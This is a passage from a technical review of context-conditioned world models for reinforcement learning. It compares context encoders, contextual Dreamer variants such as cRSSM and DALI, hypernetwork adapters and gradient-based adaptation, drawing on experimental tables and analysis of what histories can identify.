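| Pushed box (10⁻³) | 11.79 | 4.95 | 6.73 | 7.17 | 9.56 |
| Hopper (10⁻³) | 5.53 | 5.87 | 4.62 | 4.13 | 8.33 |
| Swimmer (10⁻³) | 45.47 | 8.91 | 1.72 | 10.23 | 3.21 |
| Humanoid (10⁻¹) | 8.57 | 7.28 | 2.39 | 3.04 | 2.34 |
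| Real robot (10⁻³) | 6.30 | n/a | 3.44 | 3.50 | 3.81 |

At least one encoder outperformed the true parameters in four of the five simulated environments, even though the parameters determine the dynamics completely. A network given the parameters still has to learn how they affect the motion, and it may generalise poorly to values not seen in training. Evans and colleagues suggest that many parameters may produce only a few kinds of behaviour, which are easier to recognise than the parameters are to interpret. The exception is the pushed box, where the position of the centre of mass causes most of the variation, so knowing it helps more than observing a few trial pushes.

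These are mostly tests of interpolation. Evans and colleagues cut each parameter's range into 30 slices, used 80% for training and split the rest between validation and testing, so an unseen value usually lies between values seen in training. The experiments on Hopper, Swimmer and Humanoid also used 128 transitions as context, more than ten times CaDM's window.

In the real-robot experiment, an arm pushed household objects so that they slid to a target beyond its reach. The models were trained on 20 slides of each of 27 objects and tested on ten new ones, some of them on a foam surface absent from training. With four context slides per object, the transformer version put the object within 5 cm of the target in 57.1% of trials, compared with 42.6% without context. Of the three encoders, the transformer had both the highest prediction error and the highest success rate. However, context reduced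 the success rate for a first-aid kit from 70% to 50%.

### What later methods kept

Two parts of this work recur in later world models. The first is an encoder that reads transitions from the current environment, so that its output changes while the weights stay fixed. The second is that the encoder is trained on the error in predicting what happens next, without labels for the dynamics. The context-conditioned Dreamer agents of Röder and colleagues and the visual world models of Yan and colleagues use both.

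The later methods of Evans and colleagues, Guo and colleagues, Röder and colleagues, and Yan and colleagues train without a backward model. They also avoid specialised heads, which require the agent to choose one at test time. The requirement that the latent persist remains in various forms. ProtoCAD, for example, applies it to the two halves of its sequences.

Later methods use longer histories. CaDM used at most ten steps, Röder and colleagues use windows of 50, and Yan and colleagues supply up to 256 transitions. Like Evans and colleagues, Yan and colleagues treat the transitions as an unordered set, and reversing the order of all 256 left their model's accuracy unchanged at 69.1%. They also replaced the single context vector with a predictor that looks up the stored transitions relevant to each new prediction. A fixed vector of eight or ten numbers has to summarise the dynamics without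 information about which prediction will be needed.

### What a history can identify

Even a perfect encoder can't extract information that the history lacks. Sometimes no history could contain it. Take a pendulum that is a uniform rod of mass m and length l, with a motor that applies a torque u. At an angle θ from the upright position, its angular acceleration is

(3g / 2l) sin θ + 3u / (m l²).

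The motion depends on the three unknowns only through g/l and m l². If gravity and length both double and the mass falls to a quarter, neither quantity changes, and the pendulum responds to every torque exactly as before. An agent that observes only the angle and the torque cannot tell the two cases apart, but it does not need to, because a model with the right values of g/l and m l² predicts the angle perfectly.

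For this reason, the theory does not guarantee recovery of the true parameters. *Ada-Diffuser* (2026) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, short blocks of a trajectory determine the hidden context up to differences that leave the observed data unchanged. These blocks include a few steps after the moment in question, which are available in a recording but not to an agent while it is acting. Learned latents also need not correspond to physical parameters. When Röder and colleagues changed one entry of their latent in the task of swinging a ball on a string into a cup, the imagined ball moved as if the string had become shorter and gravity stronger at once, both of which make the ball swing faster.

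A latent inferred from recent transitions can be wrong when two contexts behave the same under the actions in the history but differently under others. Suppose a robot arm pushes an object up to a speed v and lets it slide. If friction is uniform, the object stops after a distance of v² / (2μg), where μ is the coefficient of friction. The mass cancels out, so the friction can be inferred from slides but the mass cannot. This does no harm as long as the robot only slides things. If it then has to lift the object, the latent may be badly wrong about the weight, even though the model has predicted every slide correctly.

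Other histories are too uneventful to identify anything. *RL for Latent MDPs* (2021), a theoretical work on learning when the agent faces one of several hidden MDPs, gives a sufficient condition for inferring the context from a trajectory. For any two of the MDPs, and for every state and action, the probabilities of the next state and reward must differ by at least some δ > 0:

‖p₁(s', r | s, a) − p₂(s', r | s, a)‖₁ ≥ δ.

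Each step then provides some evidence, and on the order of 1/δ² steps are enough to tell two candidates apart. The learner also needs a reasonably accurate initial model of each MDP to match trajectories against.

Physical systems usually violate the condition, as the cart does whenever it rolls without a push. An agent can infer g/l but not m l² from a pendulum that swings without torque. The condition also conflicts with the assumption by Modi and colleagues that similar contexts have similar dynamics. Under that assumption, for any given δ, two contexts that are close enough differ by less than δ, and no short history can separate them. Confusing them causes little prediction error, because their dynamics are nearly equal. Identifying the exact context is therefore a stricter goal than predicting well.

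Repeating the same transition adds little evidence. When Yan and colleagues filled the context with 256 copies of one valid transition, accuracy on unseen pairs of rules rose only from 31.8% to 36.8%, compared with 69.1% for 256 different transitions. Transitions recorded under the wrong rule were worse than none, lowering accuracy to 22.0%.

Good control can make the recent history uninformative. While an agent swings up a pendulum, the large torques and movements give the encoder plenty of evidence about the dynamics. Once the agent holds the pendulum upright, the last ten transitions contain almost no movement, and an encoder with a ten-transition window can no longer use the earlier evidence. If something then knocks the pendulum over, the agent has to estimate the dynamics again from scratch. A longer window reduces the problem, as does a stored set of transitions like that of Evans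 and colleagues, which keeps the informative ones available.

The theory of Röder and colleagues avoids the difficulty by assuming an exploratory policy, under which different contexts lead to distinguishable trajectories. They acknowledge that this assumption may fail when rewards are rare. A planner that maximises predicted reward does not explore in this way, because its objective gives no credit for finding out the mass. Evans and colleagues propose letting the model choose its own context actions instead of receiving random ones. Environment probing already does something similar, and it outperformed the CaDM latent on Pendulum in the extreme range, which is some evidence that deliberate probing can help.

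## Putting context into a Dreamer world model

Most context encoders from 2020 to 2022 were used with a planner. In a Dreamer agent, which trains its policy in imagination, the context has to reach both the world model and the policy. Two studies have examined where the context should enter the network and whether the agent needs the context's true value. In some of their tests, agents behaved better with a latent inferred from recent experience than with the true physical parameters.

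### The recurrent state-space model

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe DreamerV3, the version on which both studies build. Its world model, a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), summarises the past in two parts. The deterministic state h_t is the memory of a recurrent network. The stochastic state z_t is a random sample that describes the current observation x_t. In the small version that both studies use, h_t holds 512 numbers, and z_t consists of 32 variables with 32 possible values each. Three equations govern them:

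h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) (sequence model)

z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t) (posterior)

ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t) (prior)

The posterior uses the current observation to infer z_t, whereas the prior predicts z_t from the recurrent state h_t alone. Three other networks, called heads, use h_t and z_t to reconstruct the observation, predict the reward and predict whether the episode continues.

The training loss adds the errors of the heads to a penalty on the gap between the posterior q and the prior p. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(q/p) under q, which is zero only when the two distributions agree. Reducing it trains the prior to predict the next observation. It also trains the posterior, with a smaller weight, to leave out details that the memory cannot predict.

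To imagine a trajectory, the model starts from an h_t and z_t computed from real experience. At each step, the actor chooses an action, the sequence model computes the next h, and the prior supplies ẑ because there is no observation. The actor and critic learn from the imagined trajectory after about 15 steps. In the real environment, the actor chooses actions directly from h_t and z_t, without search.

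An unmodified RSSM can infer something about a hidden context. If stronger gravity makes a ball fall faster than the prior predicted, the posterior corrects the prediction, and the correction enters h at the next step. After several corrections, h may hold a usable estimate of gravity. An imagined trajectory contains no observations and so no corrections. Any information about gravity has to persist in h and z for the whole trajectory, unless the designer supplies it again at each step.

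### Four ways to treat a known context

Prasanna and colleagues compared four agents on CartPole and Walker, assuming that the true context c is available. Two use DreamerV3 unchanged. The default-context agent trains only at the standard setting, such as a pole length of 0.5. The hidden-context agent uses domain randomisation, training on 100 contexts drawn at random from the training range without receiving their values.

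The concat-context agent receives c as an extra part of its observation o_t, so only the posterior gets it directly:

z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, [o_t, c]).

The decoder, which reconstructs the observation, now has to reconstruct c as well, which encourages the model to retain its value. But the sequence model, prior, actor and critic never receive c directly, so during imagination they depend on what h and z retain of it.

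The fourth agent uses a contextual RSSM, or cRSSM, which supplies c at every step:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, c)

z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, o_t), ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)

ô_t ~ p(ô_t | h_t, z_t, c), r̂_t ~ p(r̂_t | h_t, z_t, c), n̂_t ~ p(n̂_t | h_t, z_t, c)

a_t ~ π(a_t | h_t, z_t, c), with critic v(h_t, z_t, c)

The last head, n̂_t, predicts whether the episode continues. The posterior and prior receive the context through h_t. An imagined trajectory therefore keeps the same gravity throughout, even if h stops encoding it.

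This arrangement follows from a probability model in which the context affects both how things move and how they look. Write s_t for the pair (h_t, z_t). The model should give the recorded observations a high probability under the recorded actions and the true context, but calculating that probability would require a sum over every possible sequence of hidden states. Prasanna and colleagues multiply and divide by the posterior, then use Jensen's inequality, which makes the logarithm of an average at least as large as the average of the logarithms. This gives a lower bound that training can raise:

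ln p(o_{1:T} | a_{1:T}, c) ≥ Σ_t ( E[ln p(o_t | s_t, c)] − E[KL( q(s_t | o_{≤t}, a_{<t}, c) ‖ p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, c) )] ).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps the posterior close to the prior. Without c, the same steps give the ordinary Dreamer loss. A single prior then has to cover every gravity value until h contains enough information to distinguish them.

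### What the true context adds

The table gives interquartile means (IQMs) of expert-normalised returns over ten training runs, on contexts wholly outside the training range. The input is either the physical state ("features") or images.

| Task, input and varied parameter | Default context | Hidden context | c appended | cRSSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, images, pole length | 0.059 | 0.169 | 0.210 | 0.374 |
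| CartPole, images, gravity and length | 0.038 | 0.149 | 0.257 | 0.334 |
| Walker, features, gravity | 0.561 | 0.764 | 0.769 | 0.806 |
| Walker, features, motor strength | 0.479 | 0.571 | 0.597 | 0.674 |
| Walker, features, both | 0.520 | 0.764 | 0.727 | 0.677 |
| Walker, images, gravity | 0.546 | 0.708 | 0.733 | 0.710 |
| Walker, images, motor strength | 0.461 | 0.571 | 0.635 | 0.623 |
| Walker, images, both | 0.503 | 0.666 | 0.724 | 0.691 |

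The cRSSM gained most on CartPole with images and unseen pole lengths. All three agents that trained on varied lengths scored 1.000 inside the training range. Outside it, the cRSSM scored 0.374 and the hidden-context agent 0.169, both far below an expert's score.

On Walker with features, cRSSM also led when gravity or motor strength varied alone. When both varied, the order reversed, with the hidden-context agent scoring 0.764, the agent with c appended 0.727 and cRSSM 0.677. Agents did worse the more directly they received the true context. Inside the training range cRSSM was still the best, with 0.982 against 0.972 and 0.966, so it had learned to use the context, but what it learned did not extend to new values.

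After 100,000 steps, cRSSM led outside the training range, scoring 0.447 against 0.401 for the hidden-context agent. By 500,000 steps the hidden-context agent had overtaken it, nearly doubling its score while cRSSM improved by about half. One possible reason is that a network given c directly learns a rule fitted to the 100 training pairs, which may not work for values of c outside the training range. The hidden-context agent responds only to the motion it observes, which may be more similar to what it saw in training. Prasanna and colleagues did not test this explanation.

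With image input, appending c worked better than cRSSM on Walker in all three extrapolation tests. Prasanna and colleagues conclude that cRSSM is the best design on average over both tasks, but with image input its lead outside the training range comes from CartPole.

### Reconstructing a pole under a false length

To find out how the world models used the context, Prasanna and colleagues decoded images of CartPole, where the pole's length is visible. They encoded frames with poles of length 0.1 and 1.0, both outside the training range, and gave the models the true length. The agent with c appended could only draw the shortest or longest pole from its training range. The researchers attribute this to the discrete values of z_t, through which this agent has to pass the length. cRSSM drew a shorter, slightly blurred pole for length 0.1, and for length 1.0 it added pixels on top of the longest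 pole it had seen.

In the other test, they encoded an image of a pole and then decoded the resulting state with a false pole length as the context. If the state contains only the pole's position and angle, and the decoder takes the length from c, the new image should show the false length. The images from cRSSM matched the false length more closely than those from the agent with c appended. Prasanna and colleagues interpret this as a sign that cRSSM separates context from state, which would let it combine a new length with familiar positions.

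The evidence is a few images, with no measured error, and it concerns the pole's appearance rather than its motion. The cRSSM decoder receives c directly, so it could draw a longer pole even if the sequence model had learned nothing about how a longer pole falls. Gravity would be a harder test because its effect is visible only in motion.

### Inferring the context with DALI

Because nobody can measure c in many applications, Röder and colleagues added a context encoder to DreamerV3 and called the method Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination (DALI). They argue that the recurrent state of an unmodified DreamerV3 is poorly suited to inferring context because it has to store the gravity, the ball's current motion and the sensor noise in one fixed-size memory. Evidence about gravity may therefore arrive late or disappear.

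DALI's encoder g is a small transformer that reads a window of the last K observations and actions and outputs eight numbers. To avoid confusion with Dreamer's z_t, call this context latent u_t:

u_t = g(o_{t−K}, a_{t−K}, …, a_{t−1}, o_t).

Early in an episode, zeros fill the missing part of the window. The encoder trains together with a small prediction network w, separate from Dreamer's world model, on a forward-dynamics loss:

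L_FD = E ‖o_{t+1} − w(o_t, a_t, u_t)‖².

The idea is the same as in the context-aware model of Lee and colleagues, but without the multi-step and backward terms. Dreamer's world model takes u_t as an input, and its loss does not update the encoder.

An optional second loss, the cross-modal loss, ties the latent to Dreamer's stochastic state:

L_cross = E ‖z_t − W_z u_t‖² + E ‖u_t − W_u z_t‖².

The learned matrices W_z and W_u translate between the two vectors. Röder and colleagues intend this loss to stop u_t from collapsing to a constant. They chose z_t as the target because h_t accumulates details of the particular trajectory. But z_t changes at each step as the ball moves, while the context stays the same, so the loss also draws information about the current state into u_t. Guo and colleagues had designed their relational loss to remove such information.

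The latent can enter the world model in two ways. Shallow integration changes only the posterior:

z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, o_t, u_t).

An imagined trajectory then receives u_t once, through its starting state. Deep integration gives u_t to the sequence model, the heads, the actor and the critic, for example

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, u_t),

and keeps it fixed throughout the imagined trajectory. Shallow integration thus puts the latent where the concat-context agent puts c, and deep integration puts it where cRSSM puts c. This allowed Röder and colleagues to compare inferred and true context in the same architecture. The encoder adds little to the network's size, which grows from 15.73 to 16.45 million parameters.

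### Inferred context against true context

The experiments used ten training runs per method. Gravity varied in every task. String length also varied in Ball-in-Cup, as did motor strength in Walker and Quadruped, a four-legged robot. The table gives scores for values outside the training range. For Ball-in-Cup and Walker, the hidden-context scores are calculated from the percentage gains that Röder and colleagues report.

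| Task and input | Hidden context | True c, appended | True c, cRSSM | DALI, shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-in-Cup, features | about 0.20 | 0.227 | 0.278 | 0.372 |
| Ball-in-Cup, images | about 0.14 | 0.187 | 0.242 | 0.273 |
| Walker, features | about 0.75 | 0.702 | 0.749 | 0.781 |
| Quadruped, features | 0.220 | 0.317 | 0.258 | 0.326 |

On Ball-in-Cup with features, the inferred latent clearly did better than the true gravity and string length. With images, DALI scored 96.4% higher than the hidden-context agent, but its score was still only 0.273. On Walker with features, DALI scored 4% higher than the hidden-context agent. Giving the agent the true context did not help there, which agrees with the reversal that Prasanna and colleagues found when both parameters varied.

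Agents given the true context did best in other conditions. On Walker with images, the agent with c appended scored 0.777 outside the training range, against 0.758 for DALI. On Ball-in-Cup with images, cRSSM scored 0.625 and DALI 0.603 in the mixed test, where one parameter was inside its range and the other outside. Agents with the true context also had the highest scores in both mixed tests on Walker, where cRSSM scored 0.872 from features and the agent with c appended scored 0.861 from images. Röder and colleagues suggest that the true context helps a model interpret images.

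Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Even in the extrapolation tests on Ball-in-Cup, where DALI's advantage was largest, Röder and colleagues describe its probability of improvement over the hidden-context agent as moderate, a little above 0.6. The comparison also slightly favours DALI because it uses the version that usually did better on each task, and a user with a new task would not know in advance which to choose. The Ball-in-Cup scores come from the version with the cross-modal loss, which helped there under all conditions. The Walker scores come from the version without it, which was usually better on Walker. With the loss, the Walker score from images falls from 0.758 to 0.733.

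Since c determines the dynamics, the advantage of an inferred latent must come from the form of the information, as in the experiments of Evans and colleagues. Röder and colleagues think that agents with the true context overfit to the training values. The physics of Ball-in-Cup suggests a more specific explanation. The ball's rate of swing, like a pole's rate of fall, depends on gravity divided by length. When both parameters vary, this ratio runs from about 11 to 98 in training. A test gravity of 19.6 and length of 0.6 are both outside their training ranges, but their ratio is 33, well inside its range. An encoder that has learned to infer the rate of swing would output a latent similar to those from training, while cRSSM would receive two values outside their training ranges. This cannot explain the whole advantage, because the ratio leaves its training range whenever only one parameter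 varies.

Shallow integration did well on Ball-in-Cup and Walker, and Röder and colleagues report the main results only for that design. They suggest that it acts as a regulariser, since a noisy latent can do less damage if it enters at one point. On Quadruped, the best agent used deep integration with the cross-modal loss and scored 0.389. The shallow version scored 0.326, no better than the agent with c appended (0.317), given uncertainties of 0.03 to 0.04. The preference for shallow integration may therefore not hold for larger robots.

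### Changing the latent by hand

Röder and colleagues also tested whether the latent has a physical meaning. For each of its eight entries, they sampled observations from test episodes, inferred u_t from a window of 50 steps and imagined the next 50 steps twice, once with the inferred latent and once with that entry raised by one standard deviation. After generating 2,500 such pairs, they trained a classifier to tell altered trajectories from unaltered ones, and ranked the entries by how well it could do so.

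With all actions set to zero, changing the top-ranked entry made the imagined ball swing as if on a shorter string under stronger gravity. The Walker experiment also changed the top-ranked entry but kept the policy's original actions. The imagined robot fell and stayed down without the change, but stood up and walked on with it, as a robot with stronger motors might.

The classifier's success shows only that an entry influences the imagined trajectory, since an impossible motion would be as easy to detect as a plausible one. The researchers based the physical interpretation on a few trajectories they examined themselves, without comparing them with a simulator set to a particular gravity and string length. In the Ball-in-Cup test, which used shallow integration, the latent enters through z_t, which also describes the ball's position and velocity, so changing the latent may change the imagined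 starting state as well as the physics. The test does show that a single change at the start can influence a trajectory of 64 imagined steps, so the recurrent state carries at least some of the latent's information forward.

### What DALI's theorem covers

Röder and colleagues support their design with a theorem about the mutual information I(c; u_t), the average reduction in uncertainty about the context from knowing the latent. They state that, for any δ between 0 and 1, the encoder can reach

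I(c; u_t) ≥ (1 − δ) H(c)

after training on a number of windows of the order of 1/δ², each with at least on the order of log(1/δ)/λ transitions. H(c) is the differential entropy of the context, a measure of how widely a continuous quantity is spread, and λ is the rate at which the process forgets its past. A second inequality concerns the recurrent state:

I(c; h_t of DALI) ≥ I(c; h_t of DreamerV3) − ε, with ε shrinking as e^{−λK/2}.

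The forgetting rate comes from an assumption called β-mixing, under which observations K steps apart become independent at the rate e^{−λK}. Applied across all episodes, the assumption fails when a hidden context differs between episodes but stays constant within each one. For example, if half of all episodes have weak gravity, half have strong gravity, and a short window of motion reveals which, the chance of seeing slow falls both early and late in an episode is 1/2, however far apart the two windows are. Independence would make it 1/4. The assumption makes sense only conditional on the context, which is how the proof applies it. Even then, λ has to be large enough. Röder and colleagues take 0.1 as typical of these tasks and derive windows of about 64 steps from it, but they report no measurement of λ. They acknowledge that the assumption may fail when trajectories are highly correlated.

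The theorem also assumes smoothness and an exploratory policy under which any two different contexts can be told apart at a fixed minimum rate α per step. These assumptions conflict for nearby contexts, just as smoothness conflicts with the separation condition in *RL for Latent MDPs*. The proof avoids this conflict by replacing the continuous range of contexts with a finite set of values, so the result applies to telling apart contexts that differ by some minimum amount.

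Differential entropy also makes the guarantee depend on units. For a uniform distribution over an interval of width w, H(c) is ln w. Walker's motor strength varies between 0.5 and 1.5 in training, so H(c) is 0 and the theorem guarantees only that the mutual information is at least 0, which is true even of a constant latent. The string length has an entropy of −1.2 in metres and 3.4 in centimetres, although mutual information does not change with the units. For a continuous context, H(c) is also not the maximum mutual information, so coming close to it does not mean that the latent has captured nearly everything about the context. Ordinary entropy would avoid both problems for a finite set of contexts. For the 100 contexts used in training, it is ln 100, or about 4.6.

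The inequality for the recurrent state has a more serious problem. The proof correctly argues that if h_t receives information about c only through u_t, it cannot contain more information about c than u_t does. It then concludes that no more uncertainty about c remains given h_t than given u_t, when in fact at least as much must remain. Nothing in the argument rules out a recurrent network that ignores u_t. The claim that DreamerV3's own memory must lose a fixed fraction of the context information is also weak. The proof sets this fraction at 1 − αB/H(c), where α is now a compression factor below 1 and B is a capacity that grows with the size of h_t. For a memory of 512 numbers, B could easily be hundreds of nats, while H(c) is 2.3 nats for gravity. The fraction would then be negative, so the proof would not guarantee any loss.

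Röder and colleagues also calculate that DALI needs T/K times fewer transitions than DreamerV3, where T is the episode length, for example 1,000 steps. They assume that a context estimator for DreamerV3 would have to learn from whole episodes. But in the configuration of Prasanna and colleagues, which DALI follows, DreamerV3 trains on sequences of 64 steps, not much longer than DALI's windows.

The theorem covers deep integration, while the main experiments use shallow integration. The claim about u_t also applies to shallow integration, since the encoder trains the same way in both designs, but the claim about h_t does not, because in shallow integration u_t reaches the recurrent state only through the sampled z_t.

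Röder and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete proof would not settle whether the agent earns a higher return. In their Walker experiments from features, the agents given the true context scored 0.702 and 0.749 outside the training range, no better than the hidden-context agent's score of about 0.75.

### How much there is to infer

A context encoder can improve an ideal predictor only if the other inputs leave the context uncertain. Smirnov and colleagues cite cRSSM and DALI as examples of models that researchers compare with context-blind ones under randomised dynamics, and they ask how much information such comparisons leave to infer. Their measure, predictive headroom, is

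I(c; s' | s, a) = E[ KL( T_c(· | s, a) ‖ T̄(· | s, a) ) ].

T_c gives the probabilities of the next state in context c. T̄ is the best prediction without c, and it averages over the contexts that are plausible given the current state and action. The headroom is the average improvement in one-step prediction, in nats, from knowing the true context.

They measured it in three simple environments under random actions. In one, a hidden wind pushes an agent across a grid. In another, the agent's actions fail with a hidden probability. In the third, a hidden force pulls a moving point towards one of four corners. For comparison, they calculated how much the dynamics differ when all contexts are equally plausible, first over a fixed set of states and then over the states the agent visited.

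| Environment | Contexts equally plausible, fixed states | Contexts equally plausible, visited states | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Failing actions | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Pull towards a corner | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

The headroom is low in all three, but for different reasons. The probability of failure has little effect on most single steps, so knowing it helps little anywhere. The corners have a strong effect, but when a point is moving fast to the upper right, its motion shows which corner is pulling it. When Smirnov and colleagues reset both position and velocity every ten steps, the headroom rose from 0.112 to 0.473. It rose only to 0.143 when they reset the position alone, because most of the evidence was still in the velocity.

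These figures are for a predictor without memory. A recurrent state adds information from earlier transitions, which can only reduce the headroom for an ideal predictor. This may be why DreamerV3 with hidden context is hard to beat on Walker, but Smirnov and colleagues did not measure the headroom of Walker or Ball-in-Cup. The headroom may also differ under a trained policy, which visits different states from a random one. Real networks are not ideal predictors, so an encoder may still make learning easier when the headroom is low.

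How the agent obtains its data also matters. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents that learn from fixed datasets and cannot gather new experience. It reports that DreamerV3 failed in this setting to generalise even to new tasks from the training distribution. The researchers suspect that the policy exploited errors in the world model. An agent acting in the real environment would discover and correct such errors, so the failure does not by itself show that DreamerV3 could not infer the context.

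## Letting context change the network's weights

Agents such as cRSSM and DALI receive the context as extra network inputs, so the same weights have to produce the right behaviour under all the dynamics. Another approach is to make some of the weights depend on the context. Researchers have done this with gradient steps on recent data and with hypernetworks, which are networks that output the weights of another network.

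### A policy that has to change sign

A cart at position x, between −1 and 1, has to return to the centre of its track. A command a sets its velocity. With correct wiring (c = 1), the policy a = −2x works well because it always moves the cart towards the centre. With reversed wiring (c = −1), every command moves the cart in the direction opposite to the one intended, so the right policy is a = 2x. The formula a = −2cx covers both carts.

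A one-layer policy that takes c as an extra input has the form

a = w x + v c + b.

The context shifts the command by v c but does not change the gain w, which has to be −2 for one cart and 2 for the other. If the two carts are equally common and their positions are spread evenly around the centre, the least-squares fit is w = v = b = 0, and neither cart moves.

A hidden layer with two units solves the problem if c is exactly 1 or −1. Two units can compute |x + c|, which equals 1 + cx for these values, so a = 2 − 2|x + c| is right for both carts. But this policy can fail when c is an estimate. If an encoder outputs −0.8 for a reversed cart at x = −0.1, the policy outputs 0.2 instead of the correct −0.2 and drives the cart away from the centre.

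The alternative is an adapter, a small module inside the policy whose weight θ comes from a hypernetwork. Here the hypernetwork θ = c − 1 is enough. The policy adds the adapter's output θx to x and multiplies the sum by −2. For a cart at x = 0.5, the forward pass is:

| Step | c = 1 | c = −1 | c = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernetwork: θ = c − 1 | 0 | −2 | −1.8 |
| Adapter: θx | 0 | −1 | −0.9 |
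| Sum: x + θx | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Command: −2(x + θx) | −1 | 1 | 0.8 |

With the estimate of −0.8, the command is a fifth too weak, but it has the right direction at every position.

*Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a general version of this argument. Standard networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network is linear within each of many regions of its input, so its mixed second derivative with respect to x and c is zero wherever it exists. But the product cx has a mixed second derivative of 1. A ReLU network that takes x and c as one concatenated input therefore cannot equal cx over a continuous range of both, but a hypernetwork with an adapter can.

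The theorem is about exact equality, and a larger ordinary network can approximate the product as closely as necessary. The theorem also does not cover a context with only two values, as the two-unit policy shows. The practical reasons to use hypernetworks are that they can be smaller and that they tolerate noisy estimates better. *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks* (2020) proves that, under certain assumptions, a hypernetwork model can approximate a target function with far fewer total parameters than a network that takes an embedding of the context as input.

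Irrelevant context values cause a separate problem. Suppose the context vector has 20 entries that don't affect the dynamics and always equal 1 in training. Each first-layer unit then adds the sum of their 20 weights to its input, which has the same effect during training as the unit's constant term. If the weights average 0.1 and the entries become 0 at test time, the unit's input drops by 2, compared with 0.1 if there were only one such entry.

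### Gradient steps on recent data

Nagabandi, Clavera and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Adapt in Dynamic, Real-World Environments Through Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, changed the weights of a world model by gradient descent during the test. Their method GrBAL takes one gradient step on the last M transitions and then predicts the next K. Let L be the prediction loss, which in their simulated experiments amounts to a squared error. The adapted weights are

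θ' = θ − ψ ∇L(last M transitions; θ),

and training chooses the starting weights θ and the step size ψ to minimise

E[ L(next K transitions; θ') ].

The starting weights do not have to predict well in any environment. They only have to lead to good predictions after one step.

For the carts of 1 kg and 4 kg, a model with one weight θ predicts a change in speed of θ F Δt, and without context it learns θ = 0.625. A push of 10 N for 0.1 s changes the heavy cart's speed by 0.25 m/s. The gradient of the squared error is then 2 × (0.625 − 0.25) = 0.75, and a step size of 0.5 moves θ to 0.25. For the light cart, the same step moves θ to 1. If the heavy cart is pushed with 1 N instead, the gradient is a hundred times smaller and θ only reaches 0.621. The learned step size therefore suits data like the training data.

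A second version, ReBAL, trains a recurrent network on the same objective. The network's hidden state changes with each transition while its weights stay fixed, so it works much like a context encoder. GrBAL updates its weights at test time, so it is not a zero-shot method, although it uses only data from the current episode.

At each time step, GrBAL starts again from the trained weights, adapts them to the last 16 or 32 transitions, plans and takes one action. It works without a signal that the environment has changed. In simulation, Nagabandi and colleagues tested it on a four-legged robot when a leg failed during an episode and when the failed leg was one that had never failed in training, and on a cheetah robot running over floating blocks. It outperformed an ordinary world model in every test. On the blocks, it also beat a model trained with unlimited data from the test environment,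 probably because each block has its own damping and friction and a fixed model has to average over them. Taking gradient steps on an ordinary model that had not been trained to adapt helped in new conditions but was too slow after sudden changes.

GrBAL and ReBAL trained on the equivalent of 1.5 to 3 hours of experience. Nagabandi and colleagues write that model-free methods used 1,000 times more, but they also give that amount as about two days, which is only 16 to 32 times more.

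They also ran GrBAL on a small six-legged robot, trained on about 30 minutes of random driving on each of three surfaces (carpet, styrofoam and turf). On these surfaces adaptation made little difference. Across 12 combinations of surface and path, GrBAL followed the path more closely in five, the ordinary model did so in six, and they tied in one. GrBAL clearly beat both the ordinary model and the ordinary model with gradient steps when the robot lost a leg, climbed a slope, pulled a load or received miscalibrated position readings, none of which had occurred in training. Varied training still helped adaptation. In a simulated robot arm subject to outside forces, the model trained with the widest range of forces adapted best, and the one trained with none adapted worst.

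Later papers report much weaker results. When Lee and colleagues used GrBAL as a baseline for CaDM, it scored 55 on the Ant robot in the training environments, against 646 for a plain model, so it failed to learn the task even under the dynamics it was trained on. Guo and colleagues concluded that meta-learning methods do no better than a plain ensemble, but they took their GrBAL and ReBAL scores from Lee and colleagues, so both papers rely on the same experiment for those methods. Lee and colleagues used public code from the original project but trained on about 200,000 steps in total, whereas the original cheetah experiments collected 64,000 in every round. The low scores may reflect too little training rather than a flaw in gradient adaptation, but they suggest that the method is hard to train.

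### An adapter written from a known context

A world model can take gradient steps at test time because every transition gives it a prediction error. A policy has no such signal at test time unless it also receives rewards. *Dynamics Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Context-Aware Policies* (Beukman, Jarvis and colleagues, 2023) uses a hypernetwork to change a policy without gradient steps at test time.

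They first asked when a policy needs context. In their example, an agent has to reach a circular goal whose position is the context. If the possible goals overlap, an agent without context can head for the area they share and lose little return. If the goals are far apart, it has to visit them one after another, and its average return can be arbitrarily poor. Reversed wiring is a clear case of distant goals, and balancing poles on a cart is close to the case of overlapping goals.

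Their method, the Decision Adapter, generalises the forward pass in the table. Before a layer L_i with an adapter A_i, the network computes

θ_i = H_i(c), then x ← x + A_i(x; θ_i), then x ← L_i(x).

The hypernetwork H_i and the adapter each have several layers. Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, trains all the weights together. Because every context uses the same hypernetwork, experience in one context can improve the adapter for another. An earlier design, cGate, multiplies state features by context features element by element. The Decision Adapter can represent cGate as a special case.

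The first test was a one-dimensional system in which the state changes at the rate c·a, so the sign of c determines which way an action moves the state. Beukman and colleagues trained on c = −5, −1, 1 and 5 and tested on values from −10 to 10. The policy without context failed. Appending c to the input worked reasonably well, but the Decision Adapter did better, especially outside the training range. The Decision Adapter also did best when two coefficients varied, and appending the context came second.

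They then added irrelevant entries to the context, set to 1 in training and 0 in testing. On CartPole with varying pole lengths, all the context-aware designs scored near the maximum with no irrelevant entries, and adding one had little effect. With more, the designs that append context or use cGate scored much lower. The Decision Adapter with 100 irrelevant entries did much better than appended context with 20. The results were similar on a four-legged robot of varying mass, and on CartPole when the entries varied randomly around 1 in training and around 0 in testing.

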